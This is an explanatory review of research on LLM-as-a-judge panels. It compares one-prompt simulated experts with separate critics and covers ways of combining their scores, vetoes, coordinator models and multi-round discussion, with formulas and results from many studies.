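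The proof is by induction. Both set-ups begin with the same text. If their histories match up to some step, the model receives the same history and the same role instructions in both, so it assigns the same probabilities to every possible reply:

P(reply | role instructions, visible history)

The histories then also match after that step, and the argument repeats until the end. With ordinary random sampling, the two set-ups would produce different texts on any given run, but each possible text would still have the same probability in both, so the third condition is stricter than necessary.

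If each transcript has the same probability in both systems, so does each final score, and the two systems must have the same ICC. Splitting the roles between agents therefore cannot make scores more consistent where the proposition holds.

The researchers then compared the two set-ups on seven benchmarks. They took workflows from two systems that design agent teams automatically, the existing AFlow and their own OneFlow, and ran each workflow both with separate agents and in one conversation. The table shows GPT-4o mini's scores out of 100 for solving problems or answering questions, averaged over three runs.

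| Benchmark | AFlow, separate agents | AFlow, one conversation | OneFlow, separate agents | OneFlow, one conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 90.1 | 91.1 | 91.6 | 92.1 |
| MBPP (programming) | 78.8 | 78.8 | 81.1 | 81.4 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 93.6 | 92.9 | 93.0 | 93.3 |
| MATH (mathematics) | 55.6 | 53.8 | 53.4 | 54.1 |
| HotpotQA (question answering) | 72.1 | 68.4 | 73.5 | 73.5 |
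| DROP (question answering) | 83.1 | 81.1 | 81.1 | 81.7 |

On the seventh benchmark, TravelPlanner, one conversation matched the separate agents' success rate at lower cost. It was cheaper on most of the others too, because a server can reuse its computations for text it has already processed. For example, AFlow's cost on HotpotQA fell from $1.44 to $0.53. The researchers estimated these savings for GPT-4o mini rather than measuring them.

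OneFlow performed no worse in a single conversation, but AFlow scored 3.7 points lower on HotpotQA, a drop far larger than the variation between its runs. This doesn't contradict the proposition, because the experiments did not meet its assumptions. The single conversation kept text that the separate agents never received. With AFlow's programming workflow on Qwen-3 8B, an open model, the single conversation averaged 3,269 input tokens per problem, against 2,302 for separate agents, and raised the success rate from 86.8% to 90.5%. The extra history seems to have helped there, and it may have hurt on HotpotQA. The experiments show that one conversation is often good enough in practice, but they don't show the exact equivalence stated in the proposition.

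### What this means for a panel of critics

Proposition 1 does not cover a panel written in a single answer. In turn-by-turn role play, the program decides when the engineer speaks and gives the model the engineer's instructions only then. In a one-prompt panel, the model has all the instructions from the start. It may keep the chemist's verdict brief or leave discussion of the battery to the engineer, because the prompt also asks for verdicts from the engineer and the accountant and for a joint verdict. The probabilities of each reply therefore differ from those in turn-by-turn role play, so the proof doesn't apply.

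The proposition also doesn't cover critics with private contexts, because it assumes that both set-ups use the same visible history, and critics who evaluate alone share none. Thorne and colleagues gave each persona in their grant council a deliberate bias, such as being especially critical of the finances. If one model played every persona in a single conversation, the second reviewer would see the first review, and the ranking that followed would no longer be blind. The program could hide the earlier reviews before each turn, but it would then be making the same model calls as it would for separate critics.

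The proposition also doesn't cover mixed-model panels, since no single model can reproduce the probabilities of several different models. These panels may still be less varied than they look. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that nine judges on different models provided about as much information as two independent judges.

Even where the proposition holds, a long shared conversation may be a poor design. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested this design on problem solving, with one to eight agents on the same model taking turns and seeing the full history. On algebra questions, one large model's accuracy rose from 60.8% with two agents to 72.5% with four, then fell to 64.7% with eight, even when the researchers kept total text length constant. These figures come from only 17 questions, asked three times each. Answers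 usually became less stable as agents joined, though stability sometimes recovered in the largest groups because they gave the same wrong answers every time.

### The second expert comes after the first score

In a one-prompt panel, each expert's score can depend on the ones before it. If the three feasibility scores are a, b and c, the probability of getting that set is:

Separate critics: P(a) × P(b) × P(c)

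One answer: P(a) × P(b, given a) × P(c, given a and b)

This affects how much averaging helps. Take the noise variance of 0.2 and the item variance of 0.6 from the earlier example, and assume that every expert is as noisy as the plain judge. Let ρ be the correlation between the experts' random errors. It is positive if a run with an unusually generous chemist tends to have a generous engineer too. The noise variance of the average of three scores is then:

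(0.2 ÷ 3) × (1 + 2ρ)

For separate calls, ρ should be close to 0, which gives the average an ICC of 0.90. If the experts in one answer follow one another closely, with a ρ of 0.8, the ICC is only 0.78, barely better than the 0.75 of a single judge. But ρ can also be negative, because a model that has just written a generous verdict may make the next expert harsh for contrast. Those errors would partly cancel out, and with a ρ of −0.3 the ICC would be 0.96, higher than with separate critics. We therefore can't tell from theory alone which set-up is more consistent, and nobody seems to have measured ρ for simulated experts.

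In studies of how earlier scores affect later ones, the later scores mostly move toward the earlier ones. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, each as a single judge. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and gave an attempt number and a previous score. That score was random and always below 4, the threshold for acceptance. Seven of the eight models scored the texts lower in that condition. The average drop was 0.71 points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.41 for GPT-4.1, and the share of scores high enough for acceptance fell by 22 and 14 percentage points, respectively. Neither telling the model to disregard the information nor asking it to reason step by step reduced the effect.

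The effect might be larger or smaller in a panel. Part of the drop may come from calling the text a revision, and the experiment used only low previous scores. Those scores were also random, so any movement towards them was an error. A chemist's score, by contrast, contains some information about the proposal, so the engineer might be right to consider it, but the engineer's opinion would then no longer be independent.

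*Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara, 2024) found a similar effect within a single answer when GPT-4 scored news summaries on four criteria at once. GPT-4's scores for coherence and factual consistency had a correlation of 0.979, compared with 0.315 for human experts. The human figure is low partly because the experts rated most summaries as highly consistent, which left little variation to correlate. In a second test, which changed the order of the criteria, GPT-3.5's coherence scores had a correlation of 0.400 with the experts' when coherence came first and 0.368 when it came last. The decline is small, but it is in the direction expected from anchoring.

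The halo between criteria varies a lot among newer judges. In Sunkavalli's essay experiment, where separate calls roughly halved it, the halo ranged from 0.15 to 0.49 across all twelve judges. The average, 0.26, was about the same as for the human raters with the strongest halo. But the human figures changed greatly with the statistical model used to estimate them, so it isn't clear that the judges were worse than people. Some researchers avoid the problem by having LLM judges consider one criterion at a time, as *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* did in its main runs.

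These experiments all concern criteria or previous scores, not simulated experts. Studies of simulated populations suggest that independent calls to one model can produce less variety than a single call that answers for several people, because nothing in the independent calls tells the model to avoid repeating itself. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) compared one call that asked how a population would divide among several options with 40 separate calls that each asked for one character's choice. The most popular option got 36% in the single call and 69% across the separate ones. The simulated website users in *What Would GPT Click* clustered in the same way.

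Votes can also share the same mistakes even when their random errors are independent. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), models predicted which version of a web page or product would win a real-world test, with 16 votes per test. Votes on the same test tended to agree, whether right or wrong, so the 16 were worth only about two or three independent votes. Changing the prompt did not help much, because judges with different prompts agreed with each other far more than with the real outcomes.

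### Has anyone tested the two directly?

No published experiment appears to have compared a panel simulated in one prompt with separate critics on the same scoring task, using the same experts and model.

The closest test involves scoring criteria rather than experts. In *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025), models scored graduate students' essays in English as a second language on nine criteria, prompted in three different ways. Agreement with human raters tended to be higher when the model scored each criterion separately, but the overall effect was small, and each model gave similar scores under all three methods. If the same held for experts, the foundation would gain little by paying for separate calls. But the result may not carry over, because switching between nine criteria in one rubric requires less change in standards than switching between a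 chemist, an engineer and an accountant.

*Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* tests simulated experts on problem solving rather than evaluation. Its MultiPersona baseline, attributed to Wang and colleagues, solved 84.7% of HumanEval problems with Qwen-3 8B, compared with 83.5% for ordinary step-by-step reasoning and about 87% for each of the two automatically designed teams of separate agents. The teams had different roles and workflows, so separate calls may not explain the gap. The GPT-4o mini results are harder to use because five of the baseline's six averages are identical to those for step-by-step reasoning, which may be a copying error in the table.

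## How does combining separate critics' scores change the result?

Suppose three critics read the river-sensor proposal separately and score its feasibility. The chemist and the accountant each give it a 4, but the engineer gives it a 1 because the batteries will last only two weeks. The final score depends on how the foundation combines the three scores.

| Method | Result for 4, 1 and 4 | Where it fits |
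|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3 | Critics score the same thing and make random errors |
| Median (the middle score) | 4 | One critic sometimes gives a wild score |
| Majority vote | 4 | Yes-or-no verdicts |
| Fixed rule, such as "any 1 makes the final score 1" | 1 | One serious flaw should sink a proposal |
| Coordinator model | Depends on the reports | The reasons matter as well as the numbers |

*DLawBench* (2026), a test of how well models handle legal consultations, takes the median of three judges' scores on small points, such as whether an answer covered a particular fact. If two judges give 1 (yes) and one gives 0 (no), the median is 1, the majority's score, while the mean is 0.67, a score no judge gave. When only two judges are available, the benchmark averages their scores because there is no majority.

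Neither the mean nor the median is always more consistent across reruns. If the critics' errors are independent and normally distributed with a variance of 1, the mean of three scores has a variance of 0.33 and the median 0.45. The lowest of the three, which a strict veto would use, has a variance of 0.56. The median is more consistent when one critic occasionally gives a wildly wrong score. If scores of 4, 4 and 4 become 4, 4 and 1 on the next run, the mean drops by a point and the median stays at 4. But if 4, 4 and 2 become 4, 2 and 2, the median drops by two points and the mean by only 0.67.

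A majority vote works badly on a five-point scale, where scores of 4, 2 and 3 have no majority at all.

Combining the probabilities behind the scores can also help. If a judge gives "4" a probability of 55%, "3" 40% and "2" 5%, its probability-weighted score is 3.5, whichever score the software picks. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) found that probability-weighted scoring usually worked better than taking a single score from each judge. It requires access to the model's probabilities, which some providers don't give. It also doesn't remove all the noise if the judge reasons first, because the probabilities then depend on the reasoning.

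### What averaging removes and what it leaves

The earlier formula for the average of three experts' scores extends to any number of critics. Let each of k critics make an error with variance s², and let r (ρ in the earlier formula) be the correlation between any two critics' errors. The variance of the sum of the errors contains k variances of s² and k(k − 1) covariances of r·s². Dividing the sum by k divides its variance by k², so the variance of the mean is:

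(k·s² + k(k − 1)·r·s²) ÷ k² = s²(1 + (k − 1)r) ÷ k

If each critic's error has a variance (s²) of 1, averaging three critics' scores lowers the variance to 0.33 when their errors are independent, but only to 0.73 when the correlation between their errors (r) is 0.6. The standard deviation, or typical error, falls by 42% in the first case and 14% in the second. However many critics are added, the variance can't fall below r·s², which is 0.60 in the correlated case. Ten critics would already bring it down to 0.64.

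The same formula applies to two kinds of error, which Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, a mathematical model of panels, treats separately. Noise is new at every judgment, while bias recurs whenever the same evaluator judges the same kind of case. Arbuzov gives the example of twelve evaluators with similar training, whose biases have a correlation of 0.9. Averaging reduces their noise to 0.29 of one evaluator's. But it removes bias only as well as 1.1 independent evaluators would, from the formula for the effective number of judges:

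k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r) = 12 ÷ (1 + 11 × 0.9) = 1.1

A same-model panel is probably close to this example, because its critics' noise is nearly independent but they share many biases. If so, the panel will be much more consistent than one critic but hardly more accurate.

Averaging doesn't remove a bias that every critic shares. If the model takes manufacturers' battery claims at face value, so that every critic scores feasibility 0.8 points too high, the average is also 0.8 points too high, however many critics there are. A proposal that deserves a 3 gets about 3.8 on every rerun. Comparing two such panels doesn't reveal the bias because, as Arbuzov points out, it would count as agreement. Detecting it requires cases with known answers or planted flaws.

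Separate critics' scores can also share noise. If a coordinator summarizes the proposal and the critics read only that summary, an omission affects all three scores. The next run may produce a better summary and three higher scores. Giving each critic the original proposal avoids this.

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* measured how much errors overlap between critics that use the same model. The researchers sampled one model several times at a temperature of 0.7 and took the majority verdict on which of two answers was better. Errors, judged against the correct verdicts, had correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax models. The smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. Because the correlations include mistakes that the model makes every time, they show that extra votes added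 little accuracy, but not whether the majority verdict was more repeatable than a single one.

Giving critics differently worded instructions and averaging their scores can cancel some of the error caused by wording, which remains when one prompt is repeated. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) wrote five versions of each judging prompt that human annotators considered largely equivalent. Chance-corrected agreement was 0.89 between five runs of one prompt at near-zero temperature, but averaged only 0.40 between the five wordings over eight kinds of judgment. The models were mostly older ones, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. The researchers also tried combining several wordings selectively, which achieved 86% of the robustness of using all five at about twice the cost of a single prompt, instead of five times.

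A cutoff can make decisions unstable even when the average scores are moderately consistent. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, had two independent committees of human reviewers evaluate the same papers. The committees' average scores had a correlation of 0.55 to 0.59, yet about half of the papers that one committee accepted were rejected by the other (49.5% in 2014 and 50.6% in 2021). Arbuzov's model predicts 48.1% for 2014 and about 49% for 2021 from the correlations and acceptance rates alone. A foundation that funds only its highest-scoring proposals should therefore check how much both the scores and the list of winners change when the evaluation is rerun.

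### Panels of different models

Critics in a mixed-model panel should share fewer biases. *Who judges the judges?* (2026) summarises an early version, the Panel of LLM Evaluators, which Verga and colleagues proposed in 2024. It combined smaller models from different families. Its scores came closer to human judgments than one large judge's did, at a seventh of the cost.

Later results have been less favourable. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* applies the formula above to nine judges whose errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which made them worth 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent judges. The judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The panel's majority verdict was right 72.0% of the time, while independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached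 about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

The best single judge scored 71.8% on that set of sentences, about the same as the panel. It beat the panel by 84.2% to 77.7% on a second set, and by 91.2% to 88.7% on a related task of choosing the better explanation. Giving more accurate judges more weight barely helped. Drawing the judges from seven model families also made little difference, since correlations between judges averaged 0.39 across families and about 0.44 within them.

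According to *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, this is compatible with the 2024 result because the earlier study compared its panel with an average judge, not the best one. A foundation without correct scores to check against can't tell which judge is best, so a panel may still be a sensible way to avoid relying on the worst.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* found a similar result. The median of three LLM judges' rubric verdicts was not clearly more accurate than the most accurate single judge in any condition. The paper's separate judging system was confident but wrong in 84 cases. In runs with more reasoning, the LLM judges' median gave the same wrong answer in every one of those cases.

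Panels of different models look better at correcting overall harshness or leniency. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, rate how positive or toxic sentences were, then compared each judge's average rating with a human panel's. Combining three models with the same prompt and scale reduced the average gap by 27.9% for sentiment and 18.6% for toxicity. When the prompts and scales could differ too, the reductions were 37.0% and 34.6%. Using one model with three prompts helped less than three models with one prompt.

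The gaps were small to begin with, at 0.07 and 0.16 points on a scale from 1 to 7. Each gap is an average over about 500 sentences, so a judge that is too harsh on some and too lenient on others can still have a gap of zero. Adding a second judge brought the largest improvement, and adding more after the third brought little.

Weighting the judges differently for each item may help somewhat more. Liu and colleagues trained a small program to do this and tested it on 16 combinations of judges and datasets. Its rank correlation was higher than the strongest single judge's in 12 of the 16, and 0.039 higher on average across all of them. The best way to combine scores depended on the task and the judges.

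All these studies measured accuracy or closeness to a reference, so their results don't show whether a mixed panel gives the same score when run again.

### Three specialists and a chairman

In *Specialists or Generalists?*, Idowu and Almasoud (2026) compared a single judge with a system of separate critics and a coordinator, all running on GPT-5.1. They used 450 argumentative essays by American secondary-school students, which human raters had scored from 1 to 6. The single judge received the full rubric and returned one overall score with a reason.

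In the other set-up, one specialist scored ideas and evidence, a second scored organisation, and a third scored grammar and vocabulary, each with instructions to ignore everything else. A fourth call, the "Chairman Agent", read the three reports and set the final score under two rules. If any specialist gave a 1, the final score had to be 1. If any gave a 2, it had to be 2 or 3.

Idowu and Almasoud ran both set-ups with the rubric alone, then again with twelve scored example essays, two for each level. With examples, agreement with the human scores, measured by QWK, was 0.745 for the specialists and chairman and 0.717 for the single judge. The specialists and chairman matched the human score exactly on 57.1% of the essays, and the single judge did so on 54.0%.

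Adding the examples raised QWK by about 0.15 for both the single judge (from 0.566) and the team (from 0.592), while switching from the single judge to the team raised it by less than 0.03. Without examples, the team matched the human score slightly less often than the single judge (47.6% against 49.1%). A foundation with a small budget would probably gain more from a dozen well-chosen scored proposals than from three extra model calls.

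The difference between the set-ups depended on essay quality. The table shows how often each set-up, when given examples, matched the human score exactly.

| Human score | Number of essays | Single judge | Specialists and chairman |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 46.7% | 73.3% |
| 2 | 120 | 55.0% | 65.8% |
| 3 | 168 | 54.2% | 52.4% |
| 4 | 103 | 61.2% | 57.3% |
| 5 | 26 | 30.8% | 30.8% |
| 6 | 3 | 33.3% | 33.3% |

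The team got 21 more of the weak essays (scored 1 or 2) right and 7 fewer of the middling ones. Only 30 essays had a human score of 1, so the large gap in the first row comes from eight essays. Idowu and Almasoud attribute the gain to the chairman's rules and suggest that a single judge does better on middling essays because it can balance strengths against weaknesses.

The rules are a plausible explanation, but they can only pull a score down, and a system that gives more low scores will naturally catch more weak essays. The results by human score don't show how many better essays wrongly received a 1. The experiment changed several things at once. It did not test a single judge with the same rules in its prompt, the plain average of the three specialists, or an average of four runs of the single judge, which would have used about the same number of calls. It also did not include a one-prompt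 panel with the three specialists in a single answer.

Idowu and Almasoud measured agreement with human raters and reported no reruns, so their results don't show which set-up is more consistent.

### How a veto multiplies mistakes

Suppose that in 5% of cases, each of three specialists wrongly gives a score of 1, independently of the others. The chance that none of them does is 0.95³, or 0.857. Under the veto rule, about 14% of cases would then wrongly get a final score of 1, nearly three times the rate for one specialist. With five specialists, about 23% would. Under a majority vote of three, only 0.7% would, because at least two specialists would have to make the same mistake on the same case.

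If the mistakes are random, they also make the panel less consistent. A sound proposal would get a 1 on about 14% of runs, so two runs would disagree about the veto 24% of the time, compared with 9.5% for a single specialist. But if the engineer misreads the same sentence every time, the proposal will get a false 1 on every run, and the panel will look perfectly consistent.

Correlation between critics affects a veto differently from an average. If all three specialists made their mistakes on the same proposals, the veto would be wrong in only 5% of cases. Together, specialists who look for different flaws are less likely to miss one but more likely to raise a false alarm.

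A simple safeguard is to call a specialist again whenever it gives a 1, and to apply the veto only if the second call also gives a 1. If mistakes are random and independent, this reduces false vetoes from 14% to about 0.7%. It also misses more real flaws, because a specialist that detects a fatal flaw on 90% of calls will detect it twice in a row only 81% of the time. The second call doesn't help when a specialist repeats the same mistake.

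Arbuzov compares averages with vetoes in a simulation of hiring, which involved no language models. When three interviewers averaged their judgments, the people they hired were 1.2 to 1.7 percentage points more likely to succeed than when each interviewer had a veto. With vetoes, the decision in effect depended on the lowest of three noisy judgments. But vetoes required an average of only 1.45 interviews per applicant instead of three, because the process could stop at the first "no". A foundation that gave each critic a veto and called them one at a time could also make fewer calls.

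A veto suits fatal flaws, such as a missing safety permit, and a short program can apply it exactly as written. The chairman in the essay study was a model with the rules in its prompt, so it could in principle misapply them. When a specialist gave a 2, the model also had to choose between 2 and 3.

### Does a coordinator model help?

A coordinator that reads the reports can do things that arithmetic can't. It can see that the engineer's 1 rests on the battery and that the other two critics never considered it. But it is also another model call, with noise of its own. If that noise has variance c² and is independent of the critics' errors, the variance of the final score is roughly:

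s²(1 + (k − 1)r) ÷ k + c²

In the earlier example, the item variance was 0.6 and one judge's noise variance was 0.2. Averaging three independent critics reduces the noise variance to 0.067. If the coordinator adds 0.15, the total is 0.217 and the ICC is 0.73, slightly worse than a single judge's 0.75. This could be one reason the grant council of Thorne and colleagues, whose chair wrote the final verdict, was no more consistent than one reviewer. The foundation can measure the coordinator's noise variance, c², by running the coordinator several times on one saved set of reports.

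Evidence on how a coordinator should use the reports comes mainly from tasks other than scoring. *When Agents Disagree* (Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev, 2026) compared answers from teams of models with one model's answers on 42 tasks. A team of different models had a win rate of 0.81 when judges picked its best answer, 0.50 with a majority vote, and 0.18 when a model blended all the answers into one. A same-model team won only about half the time even when judges picked its best answer, because its answers were nearly indistinguishable. Independent judges found the same pattern, but with much lower win rates.

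That seems to conflict with the gain Do and colleagues got from merging experts' answers, but their procedure for keeping points raised by only one expert may explain the difference. The foundation could ask its coordinator to keep such points in the written verdict, and still calculate the score with a formula.

Some coordinators can also send work back to the other agents. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand, 2026) tested this on report writing rather than scoring. Two teams, each with a researcher, an analyst, a writer, a critic and a manager, wrote business reports on the same 43 laptops. The manager in the hierarchical team could reject work and order up to two revisions, while the manager in the flat team could only comment and pass work on.

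Five LLM judges rated the flat team's reports as more useful than the hierarchical team's, at 4.72 against 4.62 on a scale from 1 to 5. They also rated them as more clearly written, but that result depended on which judges the researchers included. The hierarchical team used 51.5% more tokens. Its first drafts were indistinguishable from the flat team's reports on measures such as length and vocabulary. In the revisions, the writer mostly kept the text and added words such as "may" and "could". The researchers found no measurable harm in the 11 runs where the manager never ordered a revision. Two human raters compared 20 pairs of reports, but they disagreed too much to settle which team's reports were better.

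A critic told by a coordinator to reconsider a harsh score might similarly soften it without rereading the proposal, though the study did not test this. Agachan and colleagues recommend ordering revisions only when a check finds a definite problem, such as a missing section. For a panel of critics, that could be a missing cost score or a quotation that doesn't appear in the proposal.

Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, found a larger disadvantage for central coordination, but also tested problem solving rather than scoring. In one set-up, a coordinator assigned roles to the other agents, who then worked in parallel. In the other, sixteen agents worked in a fixed order, and each read the finished work of those before it and chose its own role. An LLM judge rated the second set-up 12% to 14% higher with all three models tested. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the second set-up scored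 0.875 and the first 0.767, on a scale from 0.25 to 1.

Dochkina credits the access to finished work, which let later agents fill gaps instead of repeating what others had done. Critics who score the same proposal would lose their independence if they had the same access.

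## Do critics score better after discussing with each other?

After separate critics have scored a proposal, the foundation can combine their scores immediately or first let the critics read one another's reports and revise their scores. Discussion could correct a score based on a misreading, but it could also spread the misreading to the other critics.

### A discussion, round by round

In round 0, each critic scores the proposal alone. In round 1, a program calls each critic again with the proposal, the critic's own first report and the other critics' reports, and asks it to keep or revise its score. In the river-sensor example, the chemist reads about the battery in this round and lowers its score from 4 to 3. Round 2 works the same way with the new reports. The program stops after a fixed number of rounds, or earlier if the scores match or stop changing. It then averages the last scores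 or gives the whole discussion to a final judge.

Whether this improves on averaging the first scores depends on who gives way. Take two critics with scores x and y, where x is the higher. If the first critic moves down by a fraction a of the gap between them and the second moves up by a fraction b, their average changes by:

(b − a)(x − y) ÷ 2

Suppose two critics give scores of 4 and 2. If each moves halfway toward the other's score, both end at 3, the average of the original scores. If the first moves three-quarters of the way and the second only a quarter, both end at 2.5. So if critics only move toward each other, discussion is more accurate than averaging only when the critic further from the truth tends to move more.

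Run-to-run consistency also depends on which critics defer to the others. With the noise variance of 0.2 and the item variance of 0.6 from the earlier example, the average of three independent critics has an ICC of 0.90. If two of them always adopt the third's score, the ICC falls to 0.75, the same as for a single critic. If one critic's score instead gets a weight of 0.6 and the others get 0.2 each, the noise variance is 0.2 × (0.36 + 0.04 + 0.04), or 0.088, and the ICC is 0.87. But discussion could also reduce noise if the critics catch a mistake that one of them makes only on some runs.

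Most studies instead test whether discussion brings scores closer to human ones, usually compared with a plain single judge. None of the experiments below appears to have included a panel simulated in one prompt.

### The case for discussion

The idea of having LLM judges debate dates from 2023. *ChatEval* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gave two critics on the same model different roles, such as a member of the general public and a critic of writing style, and had them take turns speaking for two rounds. The critics compared two chatbots' answers to 80 open-ended questions. With GPT-4, their verdicts matched the human majority on 63.8% of the questions, compared with 60.8% for a plain single judge and 61.5% when the scores of critics who did not talk were averaged. With the weaker GPT-3.5, the figures were 60.0% with discussion, 53.7% for the single judge and 55.5% with averaging.

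The critics had roles both in the discussion and in the averaging, so the difference between the two comes from the discussion or from the extra calls it takes. But with only 80 questions, GPT-4's gain over averaging amounts to about two questions.

Chan and colleagues also ran each method five times at temperature zero, a rare test of repeatability. With GPT-4, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.9 percentage points with discussion, 0.7 for the single judge and 0.5 for averaging without discussion. With GPT-3.5, the figures were 0.9, 1.4 and 0.7, in the same order. Averaging varied least with both models, though five runs are too few to be sure.

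On a second task, scoring 360 replies in conversations, discussion raised GPT-4's average rank correlation with human scores from 0.658 to 0.684. The correlation rose from 0.532 to 0.630 for how natural the replies sounded, but fell from 0.774 to 0.722 for how well they used the facts provided.

Giving the critics different roles seems to have helped more than having them discuss. When both GPT-3.5 critics had the same role, "Annotator", they matched the human majority on 53.8% of the questions, the same rate as the single judge in that test. When they had different roles, they matched it on 60%.

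The format of the discussion mattered less. The researchers tried three:

- The critics take turns, and each sees everything said so far.
- All the critics write at the same time, then exchange messages.
- All the critics write at the same time, and a summariser condenses each round for the next.

The best results for all three were between 60.0% and 62.5%. Adding critics with new roles tended to help, but adding rounds did not, possibly because the message history became too long.

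Critics in a free discussion may also give in too easily. Kumar, Nargund and Sridhar (2025), in *CourtEval*, observed that when one critic defended a wrong score convincingly, another would agree. They gave the critics opposing jobs instead. A grader scores the text, a critic attacks the score as hard as it can, and a defender attacks the critic's argument. The grader then decides whether to change the score. In one example, the grader gave a summary a 3, the critic argued for a 1 and the defender for a 2. The grader settled on 2, which was also the human score.

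Kumar and colleagues tested this on SummEval, a set of 1,600 news summaries with human scores, and on the kind of conversation replies Chan's team used. The table shows the average rank correlation between GPT-4o's scores and the human scores.

| Method | Summaries | Conversation replies |
|---|---|---|
| Plain single judge that reasons in steps (G-Eval) | 0.517 | 0.622 |
| Free discussion (the 2023 method) | 0.524 | 0.652 |
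| Scorer and critic, no defender | 0.592 | 0.685 |
| Grader, critic and defender | 0.621 | 0.736 |

The courtroom version clearly beat the single judge on the summaries, but free discussion barely did. In a smaller test, results improved up to the fourth round and then levelled off. Four rounds take about 12 times as long as one single-judge call. The comparison did not include an average of 12 single-judge scores, so some of the gain could come from the extra computation rather than the argument between the roles.

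*Multi-Agent-as-Judge* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) takes its critics' roles from research papers. For questions about children's stories, a model reads papers on children's reading, lists the groups of people concerned, such as parents and teachers, and writes detailed personas for each group. The personas in each group score the work alone, then debate under a moderator that picks the next speaker. Another agent averages the groups' final scores.

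With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the rank correlation between the critics' scores and human ratings of overall quality was 0.47 on 70 question-and-answer pairs and 0.39 on 102 medical summaries. The plain single judge reached 0.31 and 0.34. Replacing the detailed personas with one-line roles lowered the critics' correlations to 0.43 and 0.30, so the detail helped mostly on the medical summaries.

The method averages the scores of many personas, which could explain much of its lead over a single call. A better test of discussion is Chen and colleagues' comparison of each group's scores before and after its debate. The correlation with human ratings rose in 15 of 20 groups. It fell in others, including the simulated language researchers, who had begun to consider vocabulary and other qualities that the human raters had not been asked about.

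Discussion might help more when the critics run on different models. In *CollabEval* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), models from Anthropic, Meta and Mistral score a text separately, giving reasons and a confidence level. If they agree, the process stops. Otherwise they discuss for up to three rounds, and if they still disagree, Claude 3.5 Sonnet decides.

The gains were small. On SummEval, this mixed-model panel matched the human score for relevance exactly 49.5% of the time, compared with 47.7% for the best of the single judges listed. The panel was also slightly ahead for coherence (40.4% against 38.9%) and about even for fluency (46.9% against 46.8%). For factual consistency with the source article, Mistral's model alone did much better than the panel (55.9% against 48.2%). On two sets of 1,000 chatbot comparisons, the panel led the best single judge by 0.5 and 1.0 percentage points,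 differences that could easily be due to chance.

Qian and colleagues did not list Claude 3.5 Sonnet among the single judges, so some of the panel's small lead may come from using a stronger model as the final judge. A simpler design without a final judge, in which the models took turns and voted if they still disagreed, did worse than the best single judge on both sets. More rounds of discussion did not help either. Accuracy on relevance was 49.4% with one round, 49.5% with two and 48.5% with three.

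### What happens when a strict judge meets a lenient one

The most detailed evidence against discussion comes from *Beyond Consensus*, published in August 2026. The study used GPT-4o-mini, three Gemma 3 models and two Qwen3.5 models as judges. They scored 600 Korean essays on content, organisation and expression, and 700 SummEval summaries on four criteria, all from 1 to 5. The baseline was a plain single judge.

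In the main discussion set-up, a strict judge and a lenient judge ran on the same model. For essays, the strict judge was to assume that the essay had flaws and give high scores only on clear evidence to the contrary. The lenient judge was to give at least a 3 unless there were obvious flaws. After scoring alone, each judge read the other's scores and reasons and revised its own, four times in all. The final score was the average of the two.

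Three further set-ups separated the possible causes. In the first, the strict judge worked alone. In the second, two judges with the same neutral instructions discussed with each other. In the third, the strict and lenient judges discussed but saw only each other's reasons, with every number removed.

The main measure was the root-mean-square error (RMSE), which squares the gaps between the judge's scores and the human ones, averages them and takes the square root. A lower RMSE is better, and large errors count for more. The researchers also reported rank correlation, which measures how closely the judge's ranking of the essays matches the human ranking. The table gives averages over the six models.

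| Set-up | Essays: RMSE | Essays: rank correlation | Essays: mean score | Summaries: RMSE | Summaries: rank correlation | Summaries: mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single judge | 0.644 | 0.504 | 3.35 | 0.682 | 0.458 | 3.94 |
| Two neutral judges who discuss | 0.733 | 0.451 | 3.25 | 0.687 | 0.447 | 3.96 |
| Strict judge alone | 0.973 | 0.499 | 2.73 | 0.884 | 0.447 | 3.67 |
| Strict and lenient judges who discuss | 0.935 | 0.424 | 2.90 | 0.813 | 0.409 | 3.83 |
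| The same, with scores hidden | 1.040 | 0.399 | 2.77 | 0.994 | 0.368 | 3.67 |
| Human raters | – | – | 3.49 | – | – | 4.29 |

When a strict and a lenient judge discussed their scores, the result was closer to the strict judge's. On the essays, the strict judge alone averaged 0.75 points below the human raters, and the lenient judge alone averaged 0.09 above. The midpoint is 0.33 below, but the pair ended 0.59 below after discussion, so the lenient judge must have changed its scores more. On the summaries, the midpoint was 0.34 below the human average, and the pair ended 0.45 below.

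The instructions may be part of the reason. For essays, they required the lenient judge to lower any score it had given without evidence, but merely allowed the strict judge to raise scores that were too harsh. For summaries, the two instructions mirrored each other, and the extra pull toward strictness was about half as large. The researchers didn't test this explanation.

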